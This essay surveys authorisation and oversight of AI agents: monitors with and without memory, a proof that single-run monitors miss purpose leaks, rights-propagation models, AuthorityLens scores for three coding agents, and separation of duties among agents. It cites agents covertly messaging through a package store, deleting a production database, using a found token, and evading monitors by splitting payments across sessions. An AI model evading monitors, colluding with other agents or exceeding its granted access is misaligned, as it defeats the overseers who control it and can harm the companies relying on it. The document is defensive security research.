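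Attackers can also tamper with the history. Kekatos and colleagues tested a rule that checks where a payment's recipient came from. One planted line in the record defeated a simple version of the rule in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Requiring the recipient's details to come from a specific lookup prevented this without adding false alarms. A company that wants a rule against paying unfamiliar suppliers therefore needs a supplier list that the agent's incoming email can't alter.

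Pandey and colleagues tested guards with and without memory on a live agent. They gave Qwen3-30B, an open model, a calendar task with a limit on how much it could disclose in total. With no guard, it exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although every action in those runs passed its own check. With a guard that compared each action with the purpose of the task, there were 20 failures, a difference that chance could easily explain. With a guard that tracked the total disclosed, there were no failures, and the guard blocked none of the 120 control runs.

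The zero is unsurprising because the last guard enforced the same limit that defined a failure. The comparison with the intent guard is more informative, as it shows that examining each action more carefully did almost nothing to prevent failures, because nothing was wrong with the individual actions. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard, so the frequency of such failures depends heavily on the model.

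A monitor can also miss a sequence that extends beyond its memory. If the accounts-payable agent makes each of its sixty payments in a new session and the monitor starts afresh each time, every session contains only one payment of $9,500, which is unobjectionable on its own. The same problem arises when several agents have separate monitors. In the OpenAI case, a monitor attached to one agent would have recorded a few notes saved to a package store, while a monitor on the store could have recorded the whole message board.

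### Rules about pairs of runs

Longer memory fixes those cases, but it does not help with every policy. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) studies policies that apply to a system's runs as a group, which it calls hyperproperties. "The average response time over all runs is under one second" is an example, because whether one slow run breaks it depends on the other runs. Formally, an ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, while a hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each treated as a set of possible runs.

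For some hyperproperties, a fixed number of runs is always enough to demonstrate a violation. If that number is *k*, the policy is called *k*-safety. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a secret split into *k* shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. If a system outputs a different share in each of *k* runs, only the runs taken together reveal the secret.

If the runs actually happen one after another, a log that spans them will show the last share going out. A rule about what the agent would have done under different conditions is harder to check, because that run never took place and so isn't in the log.

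Pandey and colleagues illustrate this with a scheduling assistant. A user asks it to find a time for a team meeting next week and allows it to share when she is free or busy. The assistant can read her full calendar, including the reasons she is busy, but finding a meeting time doesn't entitle it to let those reasons affect what it tells others.

Two possible versions of her week have the same free slots. In the first, one of the busy slots is an ordinary meeting, and the assistant offers slot 10. In the second, that busy slot is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers slot 11. Both offered slots are free, and neither message mentions an interview. But the two weeks differ only in the hidden reason for the busy slot, so that reason must have affected the offer. A colleague who learned the pattern could work out when she has interviews.

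The purpose rule can be written exactly. For a run *t*, let low(*t*) be the ordinary inputs, such as the user's request, and hi(*t*) the sensitive information the agent may read. *D* picks out the part of that information the purpose covers, which here is whether each slot is free. Let obs(*t*) be what the agent discloses, and let *α* pick out the parts of the disclosure that the policy cares about, such as the slots offered and any reason given. An agent obeys the rule if, for every two runs *t* and *t′* that it could produce:

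if low(*t*) = low(*t′*) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t′*)), then *α*(obs(*t*)) = *α*(obs(*t′*)).

If everything the agent is entitled to use is the same in two runs, what it discloses must also be the same. The two calendar runs break this rule. The paper's main result is a proof that no monitor that sees only one run can detect such a violation without also raising false alarms.

1. Take any run *t*, and imagine a system that can produce only that run.
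2. The rule compares pairs of runs, and the only pair here is *t* with itself. A run always discloses the same thing as itself, so this system obeys the rule.
3. Every possible run is therefore one that some obedient system could have produced.
4. A monitor that observes only *t* can't tell whether it came from the obedient system or from one that leaks. If it flags *t*, it will also flag the obedient system, which is a false alarm.
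5. A monitor that never raises a false alarm can therefore never flag any run, and so it misses every violation of the rule.

The assistant's offer of slot 11 shows why this is more than a matter of definition. An assistant that leaks nothing might offer slot 11 every time it is free, so even a better monitor could not tell from that message alone whether the assistant was leaking information.

The theorem covers only this one class of failure. Pandey and colleagues' ladder has seven other kinds, and a monitor limited to a single run can detect all of them, though with some false alarms for one. The detectable failures include the sixty payments and the agent that downloads a patch and runs it. The paper's title attributes the problem to per-action authorisation, but there are two separate limits. A check without memory misses chains of actions, and adding memory fixes that. The theorem's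 limit applies even to monitors with a complete memory of the run.

The theorem also assumes that the agent has some choice about what to disclose. If the user had told the assistant to offer the earliest free slot, the free slots alone would determine the answer, and a monitor could check any single run against them. The theorem also requires that the monitor raise no false alarms, a standard that few working monitors meet. A monitor could catch every leak by blocking all messages after the assistant reads a reason in the calendar, but this would also block most of the assistant's legitimate work. The theorem doesn't establish how good a compromise is possible between these extremes.

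### Experiments with one run and with two

Pandey and colleagues tested nine language models as judges on the calendar example. They wrote ten versions of the scenario and ran each three times, asking the judge to approve or block each action separately. Eight models never blocked anything in the two runs. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked a step in 3 of its 30 trials, but it also blocked one in a harmless control trial, so this looks like general caution. All nine blocked an obvious violation, forwarding information to an outsider, in all 30 trials, so the judges were not simply lenient.

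When the same models could compare both runs, eight each detected the leak 30 times out of 30, and Llama-4-Maverick detected it 17 times. So models need the right evidence, but a weaker model may still fail to use it.

The result illustrates the theorem but adds little independent evidence for it, because each action was acceptable by itself and the judges were right to approve it. The reported results also don't include how often the models flagged a harmless pair of runs when they could compare them. That matters because language models choose partly at random, so an assistant might offer slot 10 in one run and slot 11 in another for reasons unrelated to the interview. A reliable audit needs to compare many runs with each version of the hidden reason statistically, and even then no finite number of runs can give certainty.

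Pandey and colleagues ran an audit like this on Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model. They kept the free slots the same, varied the hidden reason, and found no leaks in 80 episodes, so the leak rate for that task is probably no more than 3.7%. Comparing runs can also produce false alarms if it measures the wrong thing. Their first analysis had found a statistically significant leak, but when they read the raw outputs, they saw that the model had offered identical slots in both conditions and that their software had been counting a word whose phrasing happened to differ.

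The audit is reassuring about one model on one task, but it doesn't show how a different model would behave in the same job. If the company replaced the model and the new one started leaking, a monitor that checks only single runs could not detect it.

*MELON* (2025), a defence outside the survey's six safeguards, compares runs during live use. It runs the agent a second time with the user's task replaced by a neutral prompt. If the agent still makes much the same tool calls, the instructions probably came from planted text and not from the user. A purpose audit would instead have to keep the task and change the hidden information. Someone would have to decide which information the purpose covers, and Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that this can take considerable human judgment.

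It may be easier to prevent the leak than to detect it. If the assistant composes its offers from a version of the calendar that shows only free and busy slots, the reason for a busy slot can't affect them. Pandey and colleagues say this takes one extra run and loses whatever use the hidden information would have been. For instance, the assistant wouldn't know that the busy hour on Tuesday is a lunch the user would happily move.

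## Measuring what an agent can bring about

A monitor works while the agent is running. Before granting permissions, an administrator would want to know *E*, the set of outcomes the agent could reach with them. Computer scientists first studied a narrower problem, whether a user could ever acquire a particular right, and found that even this has no general solution.

### Why no general method exists

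*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) models a computer system as a table. Each row is a user or program, each column is something it might act on, and each cell lists the rights the user or program has over that thing. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command first checks that certain rights are present, and can then add or delete rights, or create and destroy users, programs and files. A typical command lets the owner of a file give somebody else the right to read it.

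An administrator may want to know whether any sequence of commands, however long, could put a certain right into a cell that lacks it. Harrison and colleagues proved that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system.

Their proof uses the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can tell, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach its final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to imitate any Turing machine using access rights. Each program in the table stands for one square of the tape, ownership links the squares in order, and other rights represent the symbols and the machine's current state. Each move of the machine becomes a command. One particular right appears in the table if and only if the machine reaches its final state.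 An algorithm that could always predict the spread of rights could therefore tell whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, which is impossible.

The imitation needs commands that create new programs, because the tape has to grow. Without these commands, an algorithm can always find the answer, though it may take impractically long. Agents that can open accounts, issue access tokens or start other agents have commands of this kind. A real computer can hold only a limited number of objects, and Harrison and colleagues point out that this limit makes the problem solvable in principle but not easy.

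Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors in the 1976 paper, but its main result still holds. They also distinguished six versions of the problem that other researchers had tended to treat as one. The version closest to an administrator's concern asks whether a particular user can ever get a particular right over a particular file, and it is also undecidable.

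This does not prevent anyone from checking a particular system, as Harrison and colleagues explained. They advised leaving trusted users out of the check, because a file's owner can always give others access to it, which would make the answer trivial. This advice is hard to apply to agents. An administrator may reasonably trust a colleague not to hand out access, but a language model might do so because of a sentence in an email.

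### Fixed rules and hidden routes

The take-grant model makes the problem manageable by fixing the rules for passing rights around. It represents a system as a graph whose points are programs or files and whose labelled arrows are rights. A program with a *take* right over something can copy any right that thing holds. A program with a *grant* right over something can give it any right the program holds. Programs can also create new points and remove their own rights. *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* (Bishop, 1988) explains that, under these rules, an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the size of the graph whether a right can reach a given program, even if programs can create any number of new objects.

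Some of the routes are surprising. Suppose a scheduling agent can read the payroll file and has a take right over a helper agent. The helper has no rights over the scheduler, so it seems that rights can flow only from the helper to the scheduler. But if both cooperate, the helper can get access to payroll in four steps:

1. The helper creates a new container, with take and grant rights over it.
2. The scheduler takes the grant right over the container from the helper.
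3. The scheduler grants the container its own right to read the payroll file.
4. The helper takes that right from the container.

For two cooperating programs, the direction of a take or grant arrow therefore makes no difference. *Applying the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Bishop, 1990) also covers theft, in which a program acquires a right that none of its original holders gave away.

Bishop separates these *de jure* rules, which change the authority the system records, from *de facto* rules, which trace where information can go without any such change. If one program can write to a file and another can read it, information can pass between them through the file, which Bishop compares to a mailbox, although neither program has gained a right. OpenAI's agents found this arrangement in the package store. An administrator who had drawn the *de facto* arrows beforehand would have seen that every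 agent with access could send messages to every other.

Real systems have more complicated rules than take-grant, and Bishop concludes that some security policies need extra rules. More seriously here, take-grant tracks only the movement of rights and information, so it would miss the accounts-payable agent's transfer of $570,000 to a stranger, which required no new rights.

### Measuring outcomes with AuthorityLens

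Chen and colleagues' framework, AuthorityLens, starts with a fixed list of outcomes called a portfolio, which includes deleting a file outside the agent's workspace and reading a file of credentials. Each entry defines what counts as achieving the outcome, whatever tool the agent uses. For each outcome, the assessor works out which groups of principals could bring it about together. The important groups are the minimal sufficient coalitions, which can achieve the outcome but would fail if any member dropped out.

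They illustrate this with a bank that may need to compensate a client. If the case handler has no access to payments, no coalition can pay the client. If the case handler can pay directly, the minimal coalition is {case handler}. If the case handler can only request a payment and a reviewer must approve it, the minimal coalition is {case handler, reviewer}.

Let *X* be the portfolio and *R* the outcomes in it that at least one coalition can achieve. For an outcome *x*, let *m*(*x*) be the size of the smallest coalition that can achieve it, and let *d*(*p*, *x*) be the size of the smallest minimal coalition that includes principal *p*. If no minimal coalition includes *p*, then *d*(*p*, *x*) is infinite and 1/*d*(*p*, *x*) counts as zero. The three measures are:

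- System Authority: *v* = |*R*| / |*X*|, the share of the portfolio that the system can achieve at all.
- Authority Separation: *m̄* = (sum of *m*(*x*) over *R*) / |*R*|, the average number of principals an achievable outcome needs.
- Principal Authority: *a*(*p*) = (sum of 1/*d*(*p*, *x*) over *X*) / |*X*|. A principal scores 1 for an outcome it can achieve alone, 1/2 if it needs one partner, 1/3 if it needs two, and so on, averaged over the whole portfolio.

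Chen and colleagues applied these measures to three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode) in 13 configurations. Their portfolio has 599 outcomes, ranging from reading private files to changing who has access to a system. The researchers read the products' source code and ran controlled experiments to find the routes to each outcome.

In Codex's Ask mode, the user has to approve some of the assistant's actions. The assistant can achieve 318 outcomes alone and another 279 with the user's approval, while two are out of reach. Its Principal Authority is therefore

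(318 × 1 + 279 × 1/2 + 2 × 0) / 599 = 457.5 / 599 = 0.764.

The user's contribution is necessary only for the 279, so the user scores 139.5 / 599 = 0.233. The two scores don't add up to 1 because each measures what one principal can do, not its share of a fixed total.

The table gives the results for all 13 configurations, combining those with identical figures. "Model review" means a second language model must approve the assistant's actions.

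| Configuration | One principal is enough | Two needed | Three needed | Out of reach | Authority Separation | Main assistant's Principal Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Ask; Codex Auto | 318 | 279 | 0 | 2 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex Full Access | 599 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| OpenCode Build; OpenCode Plan | 537 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini Default | 79 | 473 | 0 | 47 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
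| Gemini Default + model review | 11 | 68 | 473 | 47 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
| Gemini Auto-edit | 170 | 382 | 0 | 47 | 1.692 | 0.603 |
| Gemini Auto-edit + model review | 11 | 159 | 382 | 47 | 2.672 | 0.364 |
| Gemini Yolo | 545 | 7 | 0 | 47 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini Yolo + model review | 11 | 534 | 7 | 47 | 1.993 | 0.468 |
| Gemini Plan | 69 | 7 | 0 | 523 | 1.092 | 0.121 |
| Gemini Plan + model review | 11 | 58 | 7 | 523 | 1.947 | 0.071 |

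Codex's Full Access mode adds only two outcomes to the 597 already achievable in Ask mode. It mainly removes the need for anyone's approval. The assistant can bring about 53% of the achievable outcomes without approval in Ask mode, and 100% in Full Access.

OpenCode's Plan mode is meant for planning, but the agent can still run shell commands, so it can achieve the same 537 outcomes as in Build mode, each with a single principal. Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of achievable outcomes falls from 552 to 76. Across all three products, shell access makes a large share of the portfolio achievable, so the number of tools an agent has is a poor guide to what it can do.

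Gemini's Plan mode also shows that a lower Authority Separation score doesn't always mean weaker control, so an administrator shouldn't read the score alone. Plan mode scores 1.092 and Default mode scores 1.857, but Plan mode makes 476 more outcomes unreachable than Default mode does.

Chen and colleagues also found ways to bypass command checks in Codex and OpenCode. These bypasses removed the need for a reviewer only where no sandbox limited what the command could reach.

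### Authority replication

Companies often add agents hoping they will check one another. Chen and colleagues distinguish two effects of adding an agent B to an existing agent A. In authority replication, B can also achieve the outcome alone, so the minimal coalitions become {A} and {B}. In authority separation, A can no longer achieve the outcome without B, so the only minimal coalition is {A, B}.

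The products mostly give the extra agents they start the same authority as the main agent. Each eligible agent that Codex starts has the same score as the main one, 0.764 in Ask mode and 1.000 in Full Access. OpenCode's Explore agent is meant for looking through code, but it scores 0.896, the same as the main agent, and can achieve all 537 outcomes alone. Gemini gives some of its extra agents much less authority. Its Investigator scores 0.115 without model review, and its help agent scores zero.

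A reviewer can add both separation and replication. Codex's Auto mode replaces the approving user with a language model called Guardian. The assistant still needs approval for 279 outcomes, but Guardian can achieve 134 others without the assistant. Most of those only involve reading, but 27 change something, such as the state of a terminal or another running program, even though Guardian's permission profile is configured as read-only.

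If the accounts-payable company started a second identical agent to clear a backlog, that would be replication, because either agent could send the $570,000 alone. Giving one agent control of supplier records and the other control of payments would create separation, provided the payments agent could pay only recorded suppliers. AuthorityLens would then count two principals, even if both agents ran on the same model and would make the same mistake.

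### Least autonomy and the influence graph

Parisel tries to find dangerous combinations without a list of outcomes. His principle of least autonomy limits what agents can do through one another as well as what each may do directly. It starts from the idea that a combination of permissions deserves more attention if it spans distant parts of a company.

He arranges the company's resources in a tree, with the whole company at the top, then divisions, departments and teams, and individual resources at the bottom. For two actions *a* and *b* on different resources, the distance is

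*d*(*a*, *b*) = *F* × 2^−(2*D* + 1),

where *D* is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both resources, counting the whole company as 0. *F* is a multiplier between 1 and 2 that rises with the sensitivity of the resources. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of zero.

In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering both belong to Operations, which is at depth 1. A sensitive resource in each, with *F* = 1.75, gives a distance of 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875. If the resources are instead in different teams within Finance, which is at depth 2, the distance is 1.75 × 1/32 = 0.0547. Each level down the tree divides the distance by four, while sensitivity can at most double it, so a one-level difference in the company's structure always affects the distance more than sensitivity does.

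The influence graph has a point for each agent and an arrow from agent *U* to agent *V* if two conditions hold. First, *U* must be able to write to something that *V* can read, or the two must be able to message each other directly. Second, their influence score must be at least a threshold, *θ*. For agents connected through a shared resource, the score is the largest distance between anything *U* may write and anything *V* may read. For agents that can exchange messages, Parisel compares all their permissions and assumes that influence can run both ways, because even a reply to a delegated task could contain planted instructions.

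An agent's effective autonomy is everything it may do itself plus everything that agents further along the arrows may do. This is deliberately a worst case, as *U* may have no real power to make *V* act. The collusion test then looks for a path of arrows from one agent to another in any of three situations:

- The first agent can approve the second agent's access to something (authorisation composition).
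- The second agent can approve the first agent's access to something (decision manipulation).
- The two agents can reach, directly or through others, areas that the company wants to keep apart (cross-domain composition).

A system satisfies least autonomy if the test finds nothing, the company has explicitly allowed every arrow, and the distances within each agent's effective autonomy stay below a separate limit.

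One pair of agents from Parisel's example shows how the test works. A requester writes a market-risk report in Finance and puts evidence in a review queue. An approver reads that queue and writes its verdict to a decision queue, which controls the requester's access to a financial release. The approver can also read a deployment policy in Engineering. Parisel sets *θ* at 0.21875, the distance between sensitive resources in Finance and Engineering.

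1. The requester writes to the review queue and the approver reads it, so they meet. The greatest distance between what the requester writes and what the approver reads is from the market-risk report to the deployment policy, 0.21875. This reaches the threshold, so the graph has an arrow from requester to approver.
2. They also meet in the other direction, because the requester reads the decision queue. But everything the approver writes and the requester reads is within one Finance team, at depth 3, so the score is 1.75 × 1/128 = 0.0137 and there is no return arrow.
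3. The requester can therefore influence the agent that approves its access, and the test reports decision manipulation.

The warning is sensible, but it oddly depends on the approver having access to the deployment policy. Without that access, the approver reads only the review queue, and the requester's influence score falls to 0.0547, so the arrow and the warning disappear. Yet the path to the release is unchanged, because the requester can still supply the evidence and the approver can still unlock the release.

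This is a serious problem for the accounts-payable case. If one agent manages suppliers and another pays them, both may work entirely within Finance, in which case the collusion test would not flag the pair at this threshold. If a single agent has both jobs, Parisel would report it as a separation-of-duties concern, provided somebody has recorded that one permission unlocks the other. A lower threshold would catch more pairs inside a department, but the company would have more arrows to review.

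### What the scores depend on

Both approaches avoid the undecidability result by narrowing the problem. Chen and colleagues fix the product version, its settings and the portfolio. Parisel fixes the permissions and treats every path of arrows as usable, much like the worst-case method Miller described. Their answers therefore depend on choices made beforehand.

The main choice in using AuthorityLens is which outcomes to include in the portfolio. Suppose the accounts-payable company lists only two, paying a known supplier's $9,500 bill and making a single payment of $20,000. The agent can do the first alone and needs the manager for the second, so its Principal Authority is (1 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.75. Adding "send $570,000 to a new supplier in instalments", which the agent can also do alone, raises the score to (1 + 1 + 1/2) / 3 = 0.83. The agent's permissions are the same in both cases, but the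 first list leaves out the outcome that would ruin the company.

Chen and colleagues give all 599 outcomes equal weight and say that this is only a convention for comparing products. A company could weight them by the harm they would cause, but it would have to estimate that harm. The results also depend on the test environment. If it includes a program that is already logged in to another service, AuthorityLens counts that access as available to the agent. An assessment of PocketOS's coding agent would have been informative only if the test environment had included the token stored in an unrelated file.

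Even with a good portfolio, an assessor can miss a route. A newly discovered route can only increase System Authority or reduce the number of principals an outcome needs, so the reported figures can make a system look safer than it is. Reported Principal Authority can be too high or too low, because a new route might raise an agent's score or lower a reviewer's score by making the reviewer's approval unnecessary.

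Parisel leaves the threshold to whoever owns the company's security policy and suggests setting it at a boundary the company cares about. But the distances depend on the organisation chart. If a reorganisation moved Finance and Engineering one level down, under a shared division at depth 2, the distance between them would fall to a quarter of what it was and their arrows could disappear, even though no agent's permissions had changed. The model also doesn't represent time or quantity, so it can't distinguish one payment from sixty. The distance between reading a file and deleting it is zero, a weakness Parisel acknowledges.

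Neither method estimates how likely an outcome is. In the calendar experiment by Pandey and colleagues, one model repeatedly exceeded its disclosure limit and another never did, but a measure based only on permissions would give both the same score. Approval raises a similar problem. Chen and colleagues count even a careless reviewer as a full participant. They note that people accept most permission prompts, so an outcome that needs two principals may in practice be almost as easy to reach as one that needs only the agent.

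There is also little reason yet to think either score predicts incidents. Chen and colleagues don't compare their scores with incident records. Parisel illustrates his method on an invented company and leaves calibrating the threshold and measuring the precision of its warnings to future work. A proper test would score many deployments in advance, then compare the scores with how often each deployment produced an outcome nobody approved. That would require permission and activity data that companies have not published.

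The coalitions behind the scores are more useful than the averages. Replit needed to know that its agent could delete the production database alone, more than it needed the agent's exact Principal Authority score. A company can find the smallest coalition able to bring about each outcome it most wants to avoid. Where one agent is enough, the company can either remove the route or require somebody else to take part.

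## Separation of duties and how agents undo it

Long before computers, banks and armies had a two-man rule, which required a second person to take part in an action. Saltzer and Schroeder brought the idea into computer security in 1975. They credited Roger Needham with observing that when a lock needs two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, illustrate the control with purchase orders. A clerk who both creates and approves orders can approve a fake one and pocket the money. If different clerks must create and approve each order, two clerks would have to conspire to commit the fraud, which makes it much more likely to be discovered.

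Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, gave another reason, which matters more for agents. A computer can check that its records agree with one another, but not that they match what is in the warehouse. Clark and Wilson therefore wanted different people to perform different steps of a task, so that the records would stay accurate. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, borrow their example of a purchase with four steps: ordering the goods, checking the invoice against the order, confirming that the goods arrived, and authorising payment. A company might require at least three people to perform these steps, and never let the person who ordered the goods authorise the payment.

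In the sixty-payments case, nobody had checked whether the supplier existed. The invoices, the supplier record and the payments matched because one agent had created all three.

Separation of duties is now a standard control, listed as AC-5 in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by NIST, the US standards agency. AC-5 requires organisations to document which duties of individuals need separating, then set access permissions to match. Most of the difficulty in applying it to agents arises because it is written in terms of "individuals".

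### Five versions of the rule

Simon and Zurko collected the versions that were in use by 1997 and added the last one in this table.

| Version | Rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Static | Nobody may ever hold both roles | People often have good reasons to hold both |
| Simple dynamic | A person may hold both roles but not use them at the same time | The person can use one role, stop, and then use the other |
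| Object-based | Nobody may act on an item they have already acted on | It also blocks harmless second actions, such as correcting one's own order |
| Operational | Nobody's roles may together cover every step of a task | It also stops a person doing different steps on different orders |
| History-based | Nobody may perform every step of a task on the same item | It needs a reliable record of who did what |

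Nash and Poland proposed the object-based version after studying a security device that companies used for financial transactions. History-based rules go back to Sandhu's *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties* (1988), which attaches to each item, such as an invoice, an expression listing the steps it must go through. As people carry out the steps, the expression turns into a history, which the system checks before allowing the next step. A paper form does the same job, since the signatures on it show who has handled it.

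Sandhu's expressions are an early kind of stateful check. The monitor described earlier applies the same idea. It would let the accounts-payable agent keep all four of its permissions but pay only suppliers that another party had added.

### How hard the rule is to check

Li and colleagues define the static rule exactly. Let *P* be the set of permissions a task needs, and let perms(*u*) be the permissions that user *u* holds. If the task must take at least *k* users, then for every choice of *k* − 1 users,

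perms(*u*₁) ∪ … ∪ perms(*u*ₖ₋₁) must not contain all of *P*.

In their example, Alice can confirm deliveries and authorise payments, Bob can order goods and check invoices, and Carl can only order goods. Nobody can both order goods and authorise payments, so these permissions satisfy a two-person rule for those steps. They fail the three-person rule for the whole purchase, because Alice and Bob can complete all four steps between them. An administrator who checked each employee's permissions separately would miss this failure.

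Li and colleagues proved that checking this rule is coNP-complete. If someone names a group that breaks the rule, it is easy to confirm by adding up the group's permissions. But there is no known method that can always establish quickly that no such group exists, and most computer scientists doubt there is one.

The difficulty of the check depends mainly on *k*, the number of people the rule requires. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users. For a two-person rule, the bank would check each user individually, which is trivial. A simple search would have to check about 800 million pairs for a three-person rule and about 10.7 trillion groups of three for a four-person rule. Most companies need only two people for most tasks, so the theorem alone does not justify skipping the check. However, the company must repeat the check whenever somebody gains a role, which happens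 far more often when agents can start other agents.

### Why mutually exclusive roles only approximate it

Companies usually enforce the rule indirectly, by declaring roles mutually exclusive so that nobody can hold, say, both Purchasing and Finance. Checking that users comply with these exclusions is quick because each user can be checked separately. It is harder to determine whether the exclusions enforce the rule the company wanted. Li and colleagues proved that this problem is also coNP-complete, even when every exclusion covers just two roles and the rule requires only two people.

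Whether mutually exclusive roles enforce separation of duties depends on the permissions in each role. If one role contains every permission for a task, exclusions between roles won't stop its holder from completing the task alone. An effective exclusion can also stop working when somebody adds a permission to a role, even though the list of exclusions hasn't changed.

Even correctly chosen exclusions are usually too strict. Suppose a task needs four roles (Engineering, Warehouse, Accounting and Finance) and at least three people. Making the last three roles mutually exclusive enforces this. But it also forbids Alice from holding both Warehouse and Accounting while Bob holds Finance and Carl holds Engineering, even though the task would still need all three people. Li and colleagues proved that no set of exclusions can exactly match such a rule if it requires more than two people but fewer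 people than there are roles.

They add that software can usually solve the checking problem in practice by translating it into a standard logic puzzle for which good programs exist. The underlying problem persists in newer systems. Tan, Davies and colleagues (2025) studied a related safety question in next-generation access control, a model that grants permissions according to attributes of users and resources, and proved that the question is coNP-complete under mild assumptions. Their algorithm is much faster than brute force under realistic assumptions, but real examples of mutually exclusive attributes push it close to its worst case.

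Dynamic exclusion has a simpler flaw, which is that a user can do half the task in one role, log out, and log in again with the other role to finish it. Li and colleagues conclude that dynamic exclusion does not enforce separation of duties at all. Static rules can fail in a similar way if permissions change. In another of their examples, Bob never holds the permissions to order goods and to authorise payments at the same time, but he orders goods, loses the first permission, gains the second, and then authorises payment for his own order.

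This gap matters for agents because security teams now advise giving them extra permissions briefly and then withdrawing them. That limits what an agent can do at any one moment. But an agent that receives ordering rights at 10 am and payment rights at 11 am is in Bob's position, and only a history of each order would reveal it.

### What the rule takes for granted

The formula counts users. With human users, this works as a control on fraud and error because two accounts mean two people who could disagree, conspiring is risky, and clerks work slowly enough for others to notice. Nobody needed to write these conditions down, but none of them holds reliably for agents.

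People sometimes undid separation of duties for convenience long before AI. Simon and Zurko report that the device Nash and Poland studied kept the manager who chose authorising officers separate from the officers themselves, but its documentation suggested that small companies could give both roles to the same people. The temptation is stronger with agents, because an agent that can do a whole job is more useful than one that keeps stopping. Microsoft's July 2026 guidance on agent permissions describes how this usually happens. A team gives an agent a read-only role. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so the team grants a broader role than it intended and moves on, without anyone having decided to combine the duties.

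Shared service accounts cause the same problem less visibly. A service account is an identity for software, and several programs can use the same one. If an invoice agent and a payments agent share an account, the account must have the permissions for both jobs, so either agent can do the other's. A history-based rule doesn't help, because the history records both agents' actions under one name. The rule would block the payments agent from paying invoices that the invoice agent had properly entered, and somebody would probably switch it off to get the bills paid.

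The opposite mistake is to count one decision-maker twice. Suppose an employee drafts an order and her agent approves it under a separate identity. The log shows two principals, although the agent is carrying out her wishes. Simon and Zurko anticipated a similar problem and recommended grouping all the principals that belong to one user, so that the rule separates users and not just principals.

*ContextNest* (Sulpovar, Konsynski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for managing the documents that agents rely on, such as a company's purchasing policy. The system can require each version's approver to be a different principal from its author. It enforces this rule in the interface that changes a document's status, so a modified client program can't avoid it. But the rule only compares identities, so it would accept an approval from the author's own agent if that agent had a reviewer's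 role. The rule is also off by default, and unless an organisation turns it on, new documents count as approved as soon as somebody creates them.

Grouping principals becomes harder when an agent works across several companies' services. In *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC*, Chadwick, Xu and colleagues point out that static rules assume the system fully controls which roles each user gets. But no single system controls the roles of an agent with accounts at a bank, a code-hosting site and a cloud provider. According to several reports, the PocketOS agent gained more access just by finding a token in a file.

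Collusion is also harder and riskier for people than for agents. A dishonest clerk has to find an accomplice, and the colleague he approaches may report him. An agent that needs approval can ask another agent, and neither risks a job or a prison sentence. The agents needn't intend fraud. If the first agent writes "procurement has already cleared this supplier", the second may accept it as a fact. An instruction hidden in an invoice can also reach both. OpenAI's agents began cooperating through the package store without anybody arranging it.

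Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random who performs each step, so that conspirators could work together only by chance. This is good protection when the people differ, but choosing at random among ten copies of one model with the same instructions gives roughly the same reviewer each time.

The slowness of manual work gives colleagues time to notice fraud, and agents can remove this unplanned safeguard by working faster. Two corrupt clerks might need several days to put through sixty false invoices by hand, and in that time a colleague could ask about the new supplier. Two agents could put through the same invoices before anyone had read the first log entry.

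### When the reviewer repeats the mistake

Suppose one agent prepares payments and gets 1% of them wrong, and a second agent reviews every payment and misses 1% of the errors. If the second agent's misses have nothing to do with what caused the first agent's errors, the chance that a payment is both wrong and approved is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

In 10,000 payments, one bad payment gets through.

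Now suppose the reviewer repeats half the first agent's errors, perhaps because both run on the same model and misread the same kind of invoice. The chance becomes

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

That is 50 bad payments in 10,000, fifty times as many.

Errors get past both agents at a rate of *p* × *c*, where *p* is the first agent's error rate and *c* is the share of those errors that the reviewer misses. Testing the reviewer on ordinary payments doesn't measure *c*. A reviewer that gives the right verdict 99% of the time could catch nearly all the first agent's errors, or its wrong verdicts could fall on exactly the payments the first agent got wrong, and it would catch none. Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. A third agent with independent errors would cut the 0.5% to 0.005%, but a third copy that misses the same errors would leave it at 0.5%.

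An attacker makes *c* worse. Ordinary errors arise for many reasons, some of which affect only one agent, but someone who finds wording that fools a particular model can reuse it, and it may fool every copy.

Researchers have begun to measure how much models' errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes were becoming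 more alike as the models improved.

These findings make independence a poor default assumption, but they don't give a value for *c*. The 60% is how often the models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, whereas *c* is how often the reviewer fails when the first agent has failed. Neither study measured agents reviewing one another's tool calls, and both tested older models than companies now use. A company could estimate *c* by collecting the first agent's real errors and measuring the share that the reviewer misses.

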